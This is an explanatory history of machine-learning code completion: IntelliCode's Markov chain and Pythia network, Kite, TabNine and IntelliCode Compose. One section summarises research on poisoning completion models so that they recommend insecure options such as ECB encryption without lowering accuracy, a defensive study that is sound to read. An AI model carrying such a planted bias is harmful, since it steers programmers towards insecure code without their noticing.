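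The model behind the stars was a Markov chain, which predicts the next event from only the last few events. It works like an n-gram model, except that it counts method calls and skips all the code between them. *Code completion with machine learning* (Banuelos, Fu and colleagues, 2020), a patent that Microsoft filed in 2018, describes the model as a set of lookup tables. Each class (a type of object together with its methods) has its own table. The key is the last two methods the programmer called on that class in the same file, and the entry lists next methods, most probable first. A second table covers calls inside an `if` statement or another conditional branch. If the table lacks the pair, the program looks up the last call alone.

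In the Pythia paper, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues give an example from `os` and `shutil`, two Python modules for handling files. A script has called `os.path.isfile`, which checks whether a file exists, and then `os.remove`, which deletes it. These are the probabilities for the next call:

| Next call after `os.path.isfile` and `os.remove` | What it does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `os.rename` or `shutil.move` | gives a file a new name or place | 0.22 |
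| `os.write` | writes data to an open file | 0.15 |
| `shutil.copy` | copies a file | 0.13 |
| `os.path.isfile` | checks for a file again | 0.11 |
| `os.remove` | deletes another file | 0.10 |
| All others | – | 0.29 |

As in an n-gram model, each probability is a ratio of counts. `os.rename` and `shutil.move` probably come first because programs often delete an old file to replace it with a new one of the same name. The two modules have more than 30 functions for handling files, so two functions picked at random would include the right one less than 7% of the time.

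This design cannot help with types that programmers define themselves. If a programmer writes a class `StaffRoster` with a method `print_badges`, there is no table for the class because no public repository contains it. Shortening the key does not help, because the shorter key belongs to the same missing table. The programmer gets the alphabetical menu without any stars. Obando (2023), who managed the IntelliCode engineering team, recalls this gap as the first model's main disadvantage in the memoir *The IntelliCode story 2018-2022*.

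Microsoft's first remedy was to build more tables. From December 2018, C# programmers could have IntelliCode learn from their own code, which Microsoft's *Visual Studio IntelliCode supports more languages and learns from your code* (2018) recommends for internal and specialised libraries. Visual Studio sent information about the programmer's types to Microsoft's servers, which trained the custom model. Obando recalls that the servers at one point trained close to 14,000 such models a day. Some programmers did not want information about their code to leave their machines. The team saw custom models as a stopgap while it worked on a neural network.

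### From a Python file to a ranked menu

The following script stops at the point where the programmer has typed the last full stop and the menu opens:

```python
import os
backup = "staff.bak"
if os.path.isfile(backup):
    os.remove(backup)
os.
```

The Markov chain uses only `isfile` and `remove` from this code. Pythia uses up to 1,000 tokens before the final dot, including the `if` and the variable.

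First, a parser turns the file into an abstract syntax tree, and static analysis infers each variable's type from how the code uses it. A program then writes the relevant part of the tree as a sequence, following each branch to its end before returning to the last fork to take the next one. The sequence ends with the full stop that opened the menu. In training, the correct answer is the name of the method the original programmer called there.

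Next, Pythia replaces the names of variables with their types. `backup` holds a string, so it becomes `var:str`, and a script that named the same variable `old_report` would produce the same sequence. Bhoopchand and colleagues had also replaced names with placeholders, but theirs contained random numbers instead of the type, which determines what methods a variable has. Using types also helps when a programmer renames a module. Most people import the numerical library `numpy` as `np`, but Python would also accept `import numpy as an_unusual_alias`. With the type in the sequence, all three names lead to the vector for `numpy`.

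Replacing a variable's name with its type also discards useful words. In their 2020 comparison of completion designs, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues point out that a programmer who has just typed `array_inner_product = array1.` probably wants the method `dot`, which computes an inner product. A model that receives only the variable's type cannot use this clue. The later model read fragments of such names.

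After the replacement, Pythia's designers removed every token that occurred fewer than 500 times in the training code. Each remaining token has an embedding of 150 numbers. The embeddings go through two stacked LSTM layers with 100 hidden units each. After the final full stop, the hidden state h of the second layer represents the whole sequence in 100 numbers.

An ordinary output layer would now multiply h by a separate list of 100 weights for every token in the vocabulary. Pythia instead reuses the embeddings from its input:

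$$\hat{l} = hA \qquad y_k = \hat{l}\cdot l_k + b_k$$

The matrix A turns the 100 numbers of h into a predicted embedding of 150 numbers. To score each token k, the model takes the dot product of this prediction and the token's embedding l, then adds a learned bias b. It converts the scores y into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the 2020 ranking model. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the predicted embedding were (2, 1). Without biases, `rename`, with the embedding (1, 0.5), would score 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and `getcwd`, which returns the current folder and has the embedding (0.5, −1), would score 0. If these were the only two tokens, their probabilities would be 92% and 8%.

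A has only 15,000 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so this design removes most of the output layer's weights. It cut the model from 202 to 152 megabytes, and top-5 accuracy rose from 91% to 92% on the validation data, which the researchers used to choose between designs. A token also has the same vector whether it occurs in the context or is the answer, so the network can apply what it learns about `os.rename` in one role to the other.

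Unlike the ranking model, Pythia spreads these probabilities over a fixed vocabulary rather than over the methods that are valid at the cursor. The first version of the network can use contexts that the Markov chain's tables do not cover, but it still does not solve the problem of programmers' own types. It cannot suggest `print_badges`, for example, because that name is not in its vocabulary.

### Results on 2,700 repositories

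Svyatkovskiy and colleagues collected the 2,700 Python repositories with the most stars on GitHub, excluding forks. These repositories contained 15.8 million method calls. The researchers used 70% of the repositories for development and 30% for the final test. Because they split the data by repository, no project was in both parts, so a model could not benefit from having learned a test project's names and conventions. They then split the development data at random, using 80% for training and 20% for validation.

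The Pythia paper compares Pythia with the Markov chain and three simpler approaches. One of these, "Frequency", ranks the methods of each class by how often programmers call them. Another, "Frequency with conditions", keeps one such list for code inside `if` statements and another for the rest. For TensorFlow, the most common entry in the list for code outside `if` statements is `tf.float32`, a number format, while the list for code inside them includes `tf.gfile.Exists`, which checks whether a file exists.

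| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 36% | 47% | 0.372 |
| Frequency | 38% | 64% | 0.495 |
| Frequency with conditions | 40% | 67% | 0.521 |
| Markov chain | 58% | 83% | 0.704 |
| Pythia | 71% | 92% | 0.814 |

Alphabetical order does surprisingly well because some classes have so few methods that almost any order puts the right one near the top. (Its MRR must be slightly too low, since the two accuracies imply at least 0.377.) Frequency barely improves the first suggestion but adds 17 points to top-5 accuracy. The Markov chain makes the largest gain in top-1 accuracy, 18 points over frequency with conditions, by using the preceding calls, without a neural network. Pythia adds another 13 points.

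The benefit of the network varied greatly between libraries:

| Class or module | Recommendations in the test | Markov chain, top-5 | Pythia, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `os` (operating system) | 125,673 | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| `numpy` (numerical computing) | 113,227 | 57.5% | 69.7% |
| `list` (Python's built-in lists) | 79,406 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| `wx` (graphical interfaces) | 47,821 | 27.2% | 53.3% |
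| `tensorflow` (machine learning) | 16,620 | 51.1% | 75.4% |

A Python list has 11 ordinary methods, so five suggestions cover almost half of them and leave little room for improvement. Results improved most for large libraries, where programmers also most need help because the lists of options are long. Even so, Pythia's first five suggestions for `wx` lacked the right one almost half the time. The researchers report that accuracy rose by more than 50% for nearly 6,000 classes. This count includes classes that the Markov chain did not cover at all, so part of the improvement comes from wider coverage rather than better ranking.

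Even a split by repository can leave duplicated code in both the training and test sets, because repositories often share copied files. The Pythia paper does not mention removing such duplicates, whereas Svyatkovskiy and colleagues removed them for their 2020 comparison. In that comparison, the recurrent network with a fixed output vocabulary, which they identified as Pythia's counterpart, had a top-5 accuracy of only 76.6%.

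The test does not seem to have been harder, since ranking by frequency had a higher top-5 accuracy there than in the 2019 paper (72.0% against 64%). The network's lead over frequency ranking fell from 28 points to less than five. Duplicates may explain some of this drop, but the counterpart was also a weaker model than Pythia. It was about a third of the size, had a context of 80 tokens instead of 1,000, and did not use the syntax tree. The 92% is therefore better read as the result of one test than as a general estimate of the network's accuracy.

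### Fifty megabytes and fifty milliseconds

A completion menu has to open while the programmer is typing. In the 2019 paper, the researchers aimed for predictions in about 100 milliseconds. The product had stricter limits. Fu (2020), in *The making of Visual Studio IntelliCode's first deep learning model*, gives a memory budget of about 50 megabytes and an average prediction time under 50 milliseconds. Obando remembers a limit of roughly 60 milliseconds on low-power machines and says the program must not drain a laptop's battery too fast.

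The fifty-megabyte limit matters even on computers with several gigabytes of memory, because an editor consists of many components and would become unusable if each took a few hundred megabytes. In 2020 Svyatkovskiy and colleagues also argued that completion should work for people with old computers or no internet connection. Running a large model on a server would have avoided the memory limit, but it would have added network delay and raised the same privacy concerns as the custom models.

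The team compared four versions of the network. The sizes in the last column are those after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, validation | Original size | Quantized size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, separate output layer | 0.91 | 202 MB | 51 MB |
| Gated recurrent units, reused embeddings | 0.91 | 152 MB | 38 MB |
| LSTM, reused embeddings | 0.92 | 152 MB | 38 MB |
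| LSTM with attention | 0.93 | 164 MB | 41 MB |

The attention model was the most accurate, but Svyatkovskiy and colleagues chose the plain LSTM with reused embeddings. At 41 megabytes, the attention model would have fitted into the memory budget, but it was 8% larger and slower, and they judged that one extra point of accuracy did not make up for that. The memory limit was a reason to reject the separate output layer, which took the LSTM slightly over 50 megabytes even after quantization and did not improve accuracy. Without quantization, all four models would have far exceeded the limit.

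Training produces weights as 32-bit numbers. Quantization maps them to whole numbers between 0 and 255, which need only 8 bits each. For the weights W of one layer, the formula is

$$\beta = \frac{\max(W) - \min(W)}{2^8} \qquad w^q = \frac{w - \min(W)}{\beta}$$

Here β is the distance between two neighbouring steps, w is an original weight and w^q is its quantized value. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, β is 2/256, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.3 becomes (0.3 + 1)/β = 166.4, which rounds to 166. Multiplying 166 by β and subtracting 1 gives 0.297, so the weight has changed by 0.003. The largest weight becomes 256, one more than 8 bits can hold, so a program has to cap it at 255.

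Each of these errors is small, but they affect every weight, and each prediction combines thousands of weights. One unusually large weight also widens the steps for all the others in its layer, which is a reason to compute β separately for each layer, as Pythia's designers did.

Storing the model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 32 shrank it from 152 to 38 megabytes. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, still above the Markov chain's 83%. Fu reports that the time per prediction also fell by about three quarters. The team also retrained the version for programmers on all 2,700 repositories, including those in the test set.

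The loss from quantization was three times the gain that attention would have brought. The team accepted the loss because no version could run in the editor without quantization, while attention was optional.

### From a deployed system to a full release

Before the full release, Microsoft ran what Fu, who led the research team, called the final gate, an A/B test that gave some users suggestions from the Markov chain and others suggestions from the LSTM. The LSTM's first suggestion was about 25% more precise, and its MRR was 17% higher. These are probably relative gains, which would make them close to the gains on stored code, where top-1 accuracy rose by 22% (from 58% to 71%) and MRR by 16%. Even if the LSTM's advantage was similar in both settings, both models can be less accurate in live use than on finished code.

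The test also measured only how well the models ranked the methods, not whether programmers worked faster. Obando recalls that the team considered counting keystrokes and bugs and timing how long a line took to complete, but struggled to find a good measure of IntelliCode's effect on programmers.

Published accounts differ on when Pythia reached its users. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues described it in 2019 as "currently deployed" in the IntelliCode extension for Visual Studio Code. Obando dates its release for Python to early 2020, and Fu announced only in August 2020 that every Python user of the extension had it. These statements are compatible if the 2019 paper refers to a limited deployment. Fu describes a staged roll-out, in which a company gives new software to a growing share of its users, and the A/B test required some people to have the LSTM while others still had the Markov chain.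 The 2019 paper therefore shows that the system worked inside the editor, but not that most Python programmers were using it that year.

For other languages, including C#, Java and C++, IntelliCode still relied on the Markov chain when the paper appeared. This may explain why, in the 2020 comparison, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues cite the Pythia paper for a "non-neural" model that Microsoft had previously deployed, although Pythia itself is neural. They report that their new ranking network was 50% more accurate than that model and responded in 20 milliseconds on average, including the static analysis and the display of the menu.

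By the time the roll-out was complete, the LSTM was no longer the most accurate design. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), a study of how attackers could corrupt completion models through their training data, found that GPT-2, a transformer, completed attributes (the names after a full stop) more accurately than Pythia. Fu mentioned in the announcement that the team was already working on transformers for longer completions.

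The ranking network could finally handle programmers' own types, because it can rank a method that never occurred in its training data, such as `print_badges`. Microsoft built a network of this kind into Visual Studio 2022. According to Microsoft's *Upgrading from IntelliCode custom team completions models to deep learning* (2023), user data showed that the network worked better than custom models even on custom code, and the company switched off custom training in March 2023. According to Real Python's *Visual Studio IntelliCode*, Microsoft withdrew the Visual Studio Code extensions in November 2025 but kept IntelliCode in Visual Studio.

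The network still depended on the names in its training data, most of which were English. Obando warned that a programmer who named a class `Estudiante`, Spanish for "student", might get no starred suggestions for it.

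## Kite and Deep TabNine: start-ups selling code completion

Kite and TabNine had to sell code completion, while Microsoft could include it as a feature of its editors. Adam Smith founded Kite in San Francisco in 2014. Jacob Jackson, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, launched TabNine in 2018. In 2019 Kite ran on the programmer's computer, while TabNine's largest model ran only on remote servers.

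### Kite's local software

By 2019 Kite did all its processing on the programmer's machine. According to DevClass's *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*, the company gave low latency, security and privacy as its reasons. Kite was a desktop program with plug-ins for Visual Studio Code, PyCharm, Vim and other editors.

Its first language was Python, which is awkward for static analysis because programmers don't have to declare types. In this function, nothing tells the editor what `roster` contains:

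```python
def print_badges(roster):
    for member in roster:
        print(member.
```

An editor that relies on declared types cannot list the valid names after a full stop when the type is missing. In his 2022 post *Kite is saying farewell*, Smith wrote that Kite had built a "data-driven Python type inference engine". Such an engine generally estimates a missing type from how programmers use similar names and functions in public code. Smith also listed a program that analysed public Python packages and another that collected code from GitHub. Package analysis can supply the names that each type allows, and a learned model can then rank them, as Microsoft's 2020 ranking network did.

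The post does not explain how Kite combined these parts or when it introduced its first neural model. DevClass dates an "all-new engine for Python completions" to May 2020, when Kite also added JavaScript. In October 2020 Kite increased the number of languages it supported from 2 to 13. In February 2021 it advertised machine-learning models 25 times larger than its existing ones, so the product used learned models by then at the latest.

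### TabNine and the types that nobody labelled

The first version of TabNine learned only from the project the programmer was working on, much as Hellendoorn and Devanbu's caches did. This let it support more than 20 languages without a separate analyser for each. However, it had little code to learn from in a new project, and few examples of how to use a library the programmer had just added.

Jackson released Deep TabNine in July 2019 after training it on about two million files of other people's code from GitHub. It used the design of GPT-2, a transformer that the research company OpenAI had built to generate English text. In his announcement, quoted in Dice's *TabNine Wants to Use Machine Learning to Speed Your Coding* (2019), Jackson described the training goal as "to predict each token given the tokens that come before it".

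Jackson calls TabNine the first widely deployed completion tool to use deep learning. Microsoft's dates support this, since Pythia reached all Python users of IntelliCode only in August 2020, but the claim is harder to check against Kite.

Jackson reported that the model had learned to infer types, although its training data did not label them. In an example that Packt Hub repeats, the model treated the result of `app.get_user()` as an object with methods for changing its properties, and the result of `app.get_users()` as a list.

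Training on the next token is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose that half the variables in the training code have singular names and hold one user, while the other half have plural names and hold a list of users. Programmers follow the first kind with `set_name` and the second with `append`. A model that ignores the plural can do no better than give each method a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit per prediction. A model that uses the plural might give the right method a probability of 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.15 bits. Because training reduces this loss, it strengthens the link between plural names and list methods. The network never outputs a type, but its suggestions are similar to those of a tool that uses type information.

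Deep TabNine kept variable names, while Pythia replaced them with their types. Deep TabNine could also use comments, but a plausible name could mislead it. If `get_users()` returned a dictionary, the model might still suggest `append`, which Python dictionaries do not have. A tool that ranks only valid names would avoid this error if its analyser could determine the type.

### On the laptop, in the office or in the cloud

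Jackson warned that Deep TabNine would be too slow on a laptop. According to Synced's *Deep TabNine*, the model needed more than 10 billion floating-point operations, presumably for each suggestion. The company, which by then spelled its name Tabnine, said a later version had over 355 million parameters and took up to 1 gigabyte of memory. That is 20 times Microsoft's memory budget for Pythia. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 1.4 gigabytes, so the company must have stored them at lower precision.

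The number of parameters also determines the computing time. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it generates, so a ten-token suggestion from the 355-million-parameter model takes about 7 billion operations, plus those needed to process the code before the cursor. Graphics processors can do this quickly, but few programmers' laptops had a suitable one.

Jackson offered TabNine Cloud, a beta service that ran the model on the company's servers. It required programmers to send their code over the internet, which many did not want to do and some employers would not allow. Jackson promised these programmers a smaller model that would run on a laptop. Companies could also license the model to run on their own hardware and have a version trained on their own code.

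The company later let users download the deep model. At first, Visual Studio Code started a separate copy for each open project, so four open projects could use up to 4 gigabytes of memory. Tabnine fixed this by making all projects share one copy. In June 2022, the company made a combination of local and cloud models the default for new installations (Tabnine, 2022).

In February 2021 Kite also began to offer larger models. Its Team Server put them on a machine that the customer's company controlled.

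| Where the model runs | Kite, from 2019 | TabNine | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer's computer | Standard product | Promised in 2019, available later | Code stays on the machine, no network delay | Limited memory and speed |
| Employer's server | Team Server, 2021 | Enterprise licence, on offer from 2019 | Larger model, code stays in the company | Employer must provide the hardware |
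| Vendor's cloud | – | TabNine Cloud, 2019 | Large model on any laptop | Code leaves the company, needs a connection |

### Enthusiasm and a lack of measurements

The announcement of Deep TabNine received more than 4,000 likes on Twitter within a day, according to Synced. The Verge, quoted on Slashdot, reported that programmers had called the tool "amazing" and "insane". These were first impressions, formed when most people had seen only examples that Jackson had chosen.

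People who had used TabNine for longer were more divided. In the comments on Nicola's *TabNine* (2020), a reader, Ben Sinclair, recalled using it for about a month before "getting fed up with some of its idiosyncrasies". Sinclair had tried it a year or so earlier, so may have used the version without deep learning. Nicola, who had used the tool for a couple of months on a company project, replied that it had become "smarter" as it learned the project's patterns and naming conventions.

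Independent measurements were scarce. Packt Hub, Synced and TNW all described Deep TabNine from Jackson's announcement and gave no accuracy figures. *You Autocomplete Me* compared Pythia with a GPT-2 model that the researchers had built themselves, and examined Deep TabNine only by hand. That examination confirmed that comments influenced Deep TabNine's suggestions. OpenAI tested TabNine in 2021 as a comparison for its own model, Codex.

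Kite's best-known figure came from the company itself. DevClass quotes Smith's claim that Kite made developers "on average, 18 percent more productive", whereas the farewell post says that it made them 18% faster "when writing code". The second claim is narrower, because programmers also spend time reading code, testing and attending meetings. If a programmer writes code for three hours of an eight-hour day, working 18% faster saves about 27 minutes, or 6% of the day. Neither source explains how Kite arrived at the figure.

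### Poisoned training data

Anyone can publish code on GitHub, so an attacker can try to influence the models that learn from it. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues studied two kinds of attack, using one model based on Pythia and another based on GPT-2. In data poisoning, the attacker adds a few specially written files to the public code that developers will use to train a model. In model poisoning, the attacker gains access to a model that has already been trained and trains it further on such files.

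Both attacks aim to make the model recommend an insecure option when a programmer makes a particular security decision. The model's other suggestions hardly change, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the tampering. The programmer may not notice either, since people already choose these insecure options by mistake.

One experiment concerned ECB, an outdated encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks stay identical and patterns in the data remain visible. The GPT-2 model never gave ECB as its first suggestion for the encryption mode before the attack, but always did after model poisoning. When the researchers aimed the attack at one project, ECB was the first suggestion 73% of the time in that project and almost never in others. The existing defences they tried were largely ineffective.

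Deep TabNine was probably vulnerable to the same kind of tampering as Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 model, because it had the same underlying design and its training files also came from GitHub. They did not attack Deep TabNine itself. Running a model locally keeps the programmer's code private, but it would not have stopped a poisoned model from making bad suggestions.

### Why Kite closed

Kite stopped development in 2021. In November 2022 Smith published a technical and a commercial explanation. The technical one was that Kite had been "10+ years too early". Smith believed an AI tool had to make programmers ten times more productive to break through, and Kite's fell far short. The main obstacle was that models did not understand the structure of code, including its "non-local context", such as a definition in another file. Smith estimated that a reliable tool for generating code might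 cost more than $100 million to build.

The commercial explanation was that Kite's 500,000 monthly users would not pay. Smith concluded that individual developers do not buy tools, and that their managers might, but only for a new capability. An 18% gain in speed did not persuade the managers. The company considered moving into code search, but after seven years the team was too tired to start again.

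GitHub Copilot, an assistant that GitHub developed with OpenAI, was already on sale when Smith wrote this. Silicon Republic's *AI-assisted coding start-up Kite sunsets after failing to take flight* (2022) reports that more than 1.2 million developers had used Copilot during a free preview. It had cost $10 a month since June 2022. Smith acknowledged that Copilot showed promise but thought it "still has a long way to go".

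Whether "10+ years" was right depends on the starting point. Counted from Kite's founding in 2014, it gives 2024 or later, a reasonable estimate of when AI tools could do substantial programming work. As a forecast from 2022, it was much too pessimistic. By October 2026, DevTools Review's *Claude Code vs Tabnine (2026)* listed individual plans at $20 to $200 a month for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that works with the context of a whole project. List prices don't show how many people pay, but they make it hard to argue that individual developers never buy tools.

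Bad timing also cannot fully explain Kite's failure, because Smith conceded that the company could have built a successful business without a tenfold gain. A rough calculation supports this. At Copilot's later price of $10 a month, 25,000 subscribers, or 5% of Kite's users, would have brought in $3 million a year, which is $200,000 for each of its roughly 15 employees.

Kite gave those users little reason to subscribe. It launched its first paid product, Kite Pro, in May 2020, six years after its founding, and according to DevClass most of the functions were also in the free version. Microsoft and other large companies were giving developer tools away to attract people to their platforms, which made it even harder to charge. The 500,000 users therefore showed that programmers would not pay for small additions to a free tool, but not what they would pay for a much better one.

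Kite left the question of revenue until very late, which explains its closure better than the limits of its technology do. Those limits better explain why its product remained useful but not essential. A stronger model might have solved both problems, but Kite would have needed far more money to build one.

### TabNine's sale and the end of its own product

Codota, a larger Israeli start-up that Dror Weiss and Eran Yahav had founded in 2013, bought TabNine in 2019 and later adopted its name, as Beron (2026) recounts in *La empresa Tricentis adquiere la startup israelí de inteligencia artificial Tabnine*. Jackson worked at OpenAI until December 2020.

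The new owners focused increasingly on business customers. They raised $25 million in November 2023, when more than a million developers used Tabnine, according to Jewish Business News (2023). By February 2025 customers could also use other companies' models through Tabnine, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company introduced a platform for AI agents in November 2025, according to its own announcement. Customers could still run the software on their own servers, including ones with no internet connection, so privacy, an issue in 2019, remained part of Tabnine's business.

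Tricentis, which sells software-testing tools, bought Tabnine on July 30, 2026 for an undisclosed price. Beron cites industry estimates of tens of millions of dollars. Investors had put in about $55 million, so they may have made little or even lost money on the sale.

Tricentis wanted Tabnine's Enterprise Context Engine rather than its code completion (Tricentis, 2026). The engine builds a continuously updated map of a company's systems from its code, documents and work tickets. Before testing a change, an AI agent can use the map to check which other programs the change would affect. The engine addresses a problem similar to the lack of non-local context that Smith described in 2022, but it does so outside the language model.

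Tabnine's website now redirects to Tricentis. DevTools Review found that by October 2026 new customers could no longer buy the coding assistant, although Tricentis still supported existing customers.

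## IntelliCode Compose: a transformer that completes whole lines

IntelliCode's starred suggestions stopped at the name of a method, so the programmer still had to type what went between the brackets. In 2020 Microsoft researchers published IntelliCode Compose, a system that could complete the rest of the line. In this script, the programmer has just typed the last full stop:

```python
import os
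backup = "staff_backup"
if not os.path.isdir(backup):
    os.
```

Pythia might put `mkdir`, which creates a folder, at the top of its menu, while IntelliCode Compose might offer the full call, `mkdir(backup)`, in grey text after the cursor. Predicting the full call is harder because one method can take many different arguments, and `backup` is a name from this file.

### GPT-C and its training data

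Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) describe the underlying model, GPT-C, in *IntelliCode Compose*. It has the design of GPT-2, like Deep TabNine, but the researchers trained it from scratch on source code. They collected more than 52,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, with 1.2 billion lines in four languages:

| Language | Repositories | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 26,553 | 1.98 million | 681 million |
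| Python | 18,174 | 1.20 million | 240 million |
| C# | 4,836 | 1.17 million | 201 million |
| TypeScript | 3,255 | 0.44 million | 85 million |

The best models for a single language had 24 layers and 366 million parameters, almost ten times as many as Pythia. They used byte-pair encoding and a context of 1,024 subword tokens.

Training ran on 80 Nvidia V100 graphics processors in five machines. One pass over the Python files took 2.8 hours, and one over all four languages took 19.7. The Python pass therefore used 224 hours of processor time, about as much as DeepAPI's entire training, and its processors were faster.

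GPT-C processes code as a plain sequence of tokens. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues decided against syntax trees because building them takes time and often fails on unfinished code.

### Placeholders for strings, numbers and comments

Programmers sometimes leave passwords, access keys or personal details in public code by mistake, and a model trained on that code may reproduce them. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues include a screenshot of TabNine suggesting part of a hash in a configuration file. A hash is a string of characters computed from other data, such as a password or a file. The screenshot doesn't show where the fragment came from or whether it was secret, but it was useless to the person typing.

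To prevent such leaks, the researchers replaced the text of comments, strings and numbers with placeholders, one for each kind. In the script above, `"staff_backup"` becomes the string placeholder, while the variable name `backup` stays as it is. They kept the 200 most frequent strings and 50 most frequent numbers in each language's training data, such as `"POST"`, which programs use when they send data to a website. These are unlikely to include anyone's private password, and in Python they cover 18% of all strings and 63% of all numbers.

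Because of this protection, GPT-C cannot suggest a rare string. The editor inserts an empty string or a zero instead, and the programmer presses Tab to reach it and fills it in. The model also cannot use a comment such as "create the backup folder", whereas comments did influence Deep TabNine's suggestions. Names remain in the training data, so the model could still reproduce a confidential project name used as a variable name.

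### From a keystroke to grey text

In the 2020 version, GPT-C ran on Microsoft's servers. An editor extension sent a request whenever the programmer typed a character other than a letter or digit, such as the full stop after `os`. The server then used beam search to find several probable ways to finish the line. The search stopped at the end of the line or after a set number of tokens.

A simple beam search runs the network separately for every partial line at every step, so generating 25 tokens with 15 partial lines takes 375 runs. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues processed all 15 together, which takes only 25 runs. They also stored the attention results for earlier tokens so that the network did not have to recompute them.

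| Tokens generated | Partial lines kept | Separate runs | Batched runs | Batched, with stored attention results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 250 ms | 250 ms | 220 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1,700 ms | 1,000 ms | 820 ms |
| 25 | 15 | 7,500 ms | 3,000 ms | 2,700 ms |

In the last row, batching cut the number of runs by a factor of 15 but the time by a factor of only 2.5, because each run does more work. Like Aye and Kaiser, the team aimed for 100 milliseconds, but even the fastest search took more than twice that.

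The extension made up for some of this by reusing each response. It stored the returned lines in a trie, a tree in which lines with the same beginning share a branch. For example, if the server has returned `mkdir(backup)` and `makedirs(backup)` and the programmer then types `ma`, the extension removes the `mkdir` branch and can show the rest of `makedirs(backup)` without waiting for the server.

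Meta's completion tool CodeCompose lacked this flexibility. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) reports that any further keystroke invalidated its suggestion, so a slow one might never appear. Copilot's current model extends the idea of a cache. According to Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), one response can contain edits to several places in the code, and the editor stores the later edits until the programmer accepts the first.

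The extension still has to decide how much of a stored line to show. It starts at the root of the trie and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score. When several continuations are about equally good, any one of them has a high chance of being wrong, so it is better to stop before the lines diverge. The extension stops if no child has a score of at least R times its parent's score:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-L/\kappa}}$$

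Svyatkovskiy and colleagues set α to 0.8 and κ to 10. L is the position of the trie's root, presumably counted from the start of the line, since a count from the start of the file would almost always give an R of about 0.8. The table shows what happens if the root has a score of 1, `mkdir` has 0.6 and `makedirs` has 0.3:

| L | R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.40 | `mkdir` passes |
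| 10 | 0.8 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.58 | `mkdir` just passes |
| 30 | 0.8 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.76 | no suggestion |

The further along the line a suggestion starts, the more confident the model has to be. If `mkdir` and `makedirs` had 0.5 each, the extension would show one of them at L = 0 but neither from about L = 5, where R passes 0.5.

The researchers report that this approach raised productivity the most, but they give no figures. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) later used the rule as a baseline for a method that draws several samples from the model, treats them as lines the programmer might want, and looks for the cut-off that would be most useful across all of them. This method achieved a better balance between correct and incorrect characters than the rule did.

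### High similarity and low acceptance

Top-k accuracy suits a menu of names, but a whole line can be almost right. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues therefore used edit similarity, which is based on the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the suggestion into the original text. In its usual form, it is

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

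For example, turning `rmdir(backup)` into `mkdir(backup)` takes two edits. Both are 13 characters long, so the similarity is 1 − 2/13, or 85%, even though `rmdir` deletes a folder and `mkdir` creates one.

| Model, tested on Python | Edit similarity |
|---|---|
| GPT-C | 86.7% |
| 5-gram model | 59.7% |
| 7-gram model | 39.2% |
| 3-gram model | 37.8% |
| GPT-2, trained on English web pages | 34.6% |

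The 7-gram model did worse than the 5-gram model, mainly because it was very sensitive to unfamiliar tokens. GPT-2 trained on English also scored low, which indicates that GPT-C's advantage came from its training on code as well as from the transformer design. However, the n-gram models had no caches, so they were a much weaker baseline than the cached n-gram model that had outperformed early neural networks.

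The researchers also trained a single model of 374 million parameters on all four languages, which would be easier to maintain than separate models. Its similarity was 84.1% on Python and 74.6% on C#, two to three points below the single-language models, but 87.6% on JavaScript and TypeScript, 3.5 points above. When the researchers mixed the four languages without labels, average similarity was only 56.3%. Putting the language's name at the start of each training sample raised it to 81.5%, and training the model to identify the language as well raised it to 82.1%.

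Svyatkovskiy and colleagues also inserted the suggestions into Python files and ran a parser on them. It found 93% of the suggestions syntactically correct, and about half of the failures they inspected were merely unfinished statements. But code can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, `backup.mkdir()` is correct syntax, but `backup` is a string, and Python strings have no `mkdir` method.

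The researchers then tried the tool inside Microsoft and collected data on more than 150,000 requests. They counted every typed character as an opportunity to show a suggestion. The editor showed suggestions at 9.2% of these opportunities, and programmers accepted 10% of those suggestions.

For every 100 characters programmers typed, the editor displayed about nine suggestions, of which they accepted an average of 0.92. Accepted suggestions averaged 25 characters, so they added about 23 characters for every 100 typed, or roughly 19% of the text before any corrections. The trial did not measure whether programmers finished their work sooner, and reading the suggestions they didn't accept also took some of their attention.

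An average similarity of 86.7% is compatible with an acceptance rate of 10% because suggestions that only partly match the original code still raise the similarity score. The researchers defend counting partial matches with an example from a machine-learning script, where GPT-C suggested `AdamOptimizer` and the original programmer had used `GradientDescentOptimizer`. Both adjust a network's weights during training, and a programmer might accept the line and edit it. But few people who wanted to create a folder would accept `rmdir(backup)`, even though it closely resembles `mkdir(backup)`.

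Timing also lowered the acceptance rate. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues observed that people type a few more characters before accepting a suggestion they want. If `mkdir(backup)` appears after `os.` and the programmer types `mk` before pressing Tab, the log may contain three displays and one acceptance. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that acceptance at Meta also fell as suggestions took longer to appear, and that programmers tolerated delays of 300 to 500 milliseconds but not more than a second. Microsoft (2025) later added a setting to Visual Studio that holds back whole-line suggestions until the programmer pauses.

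### The path to Visual Studio 2022

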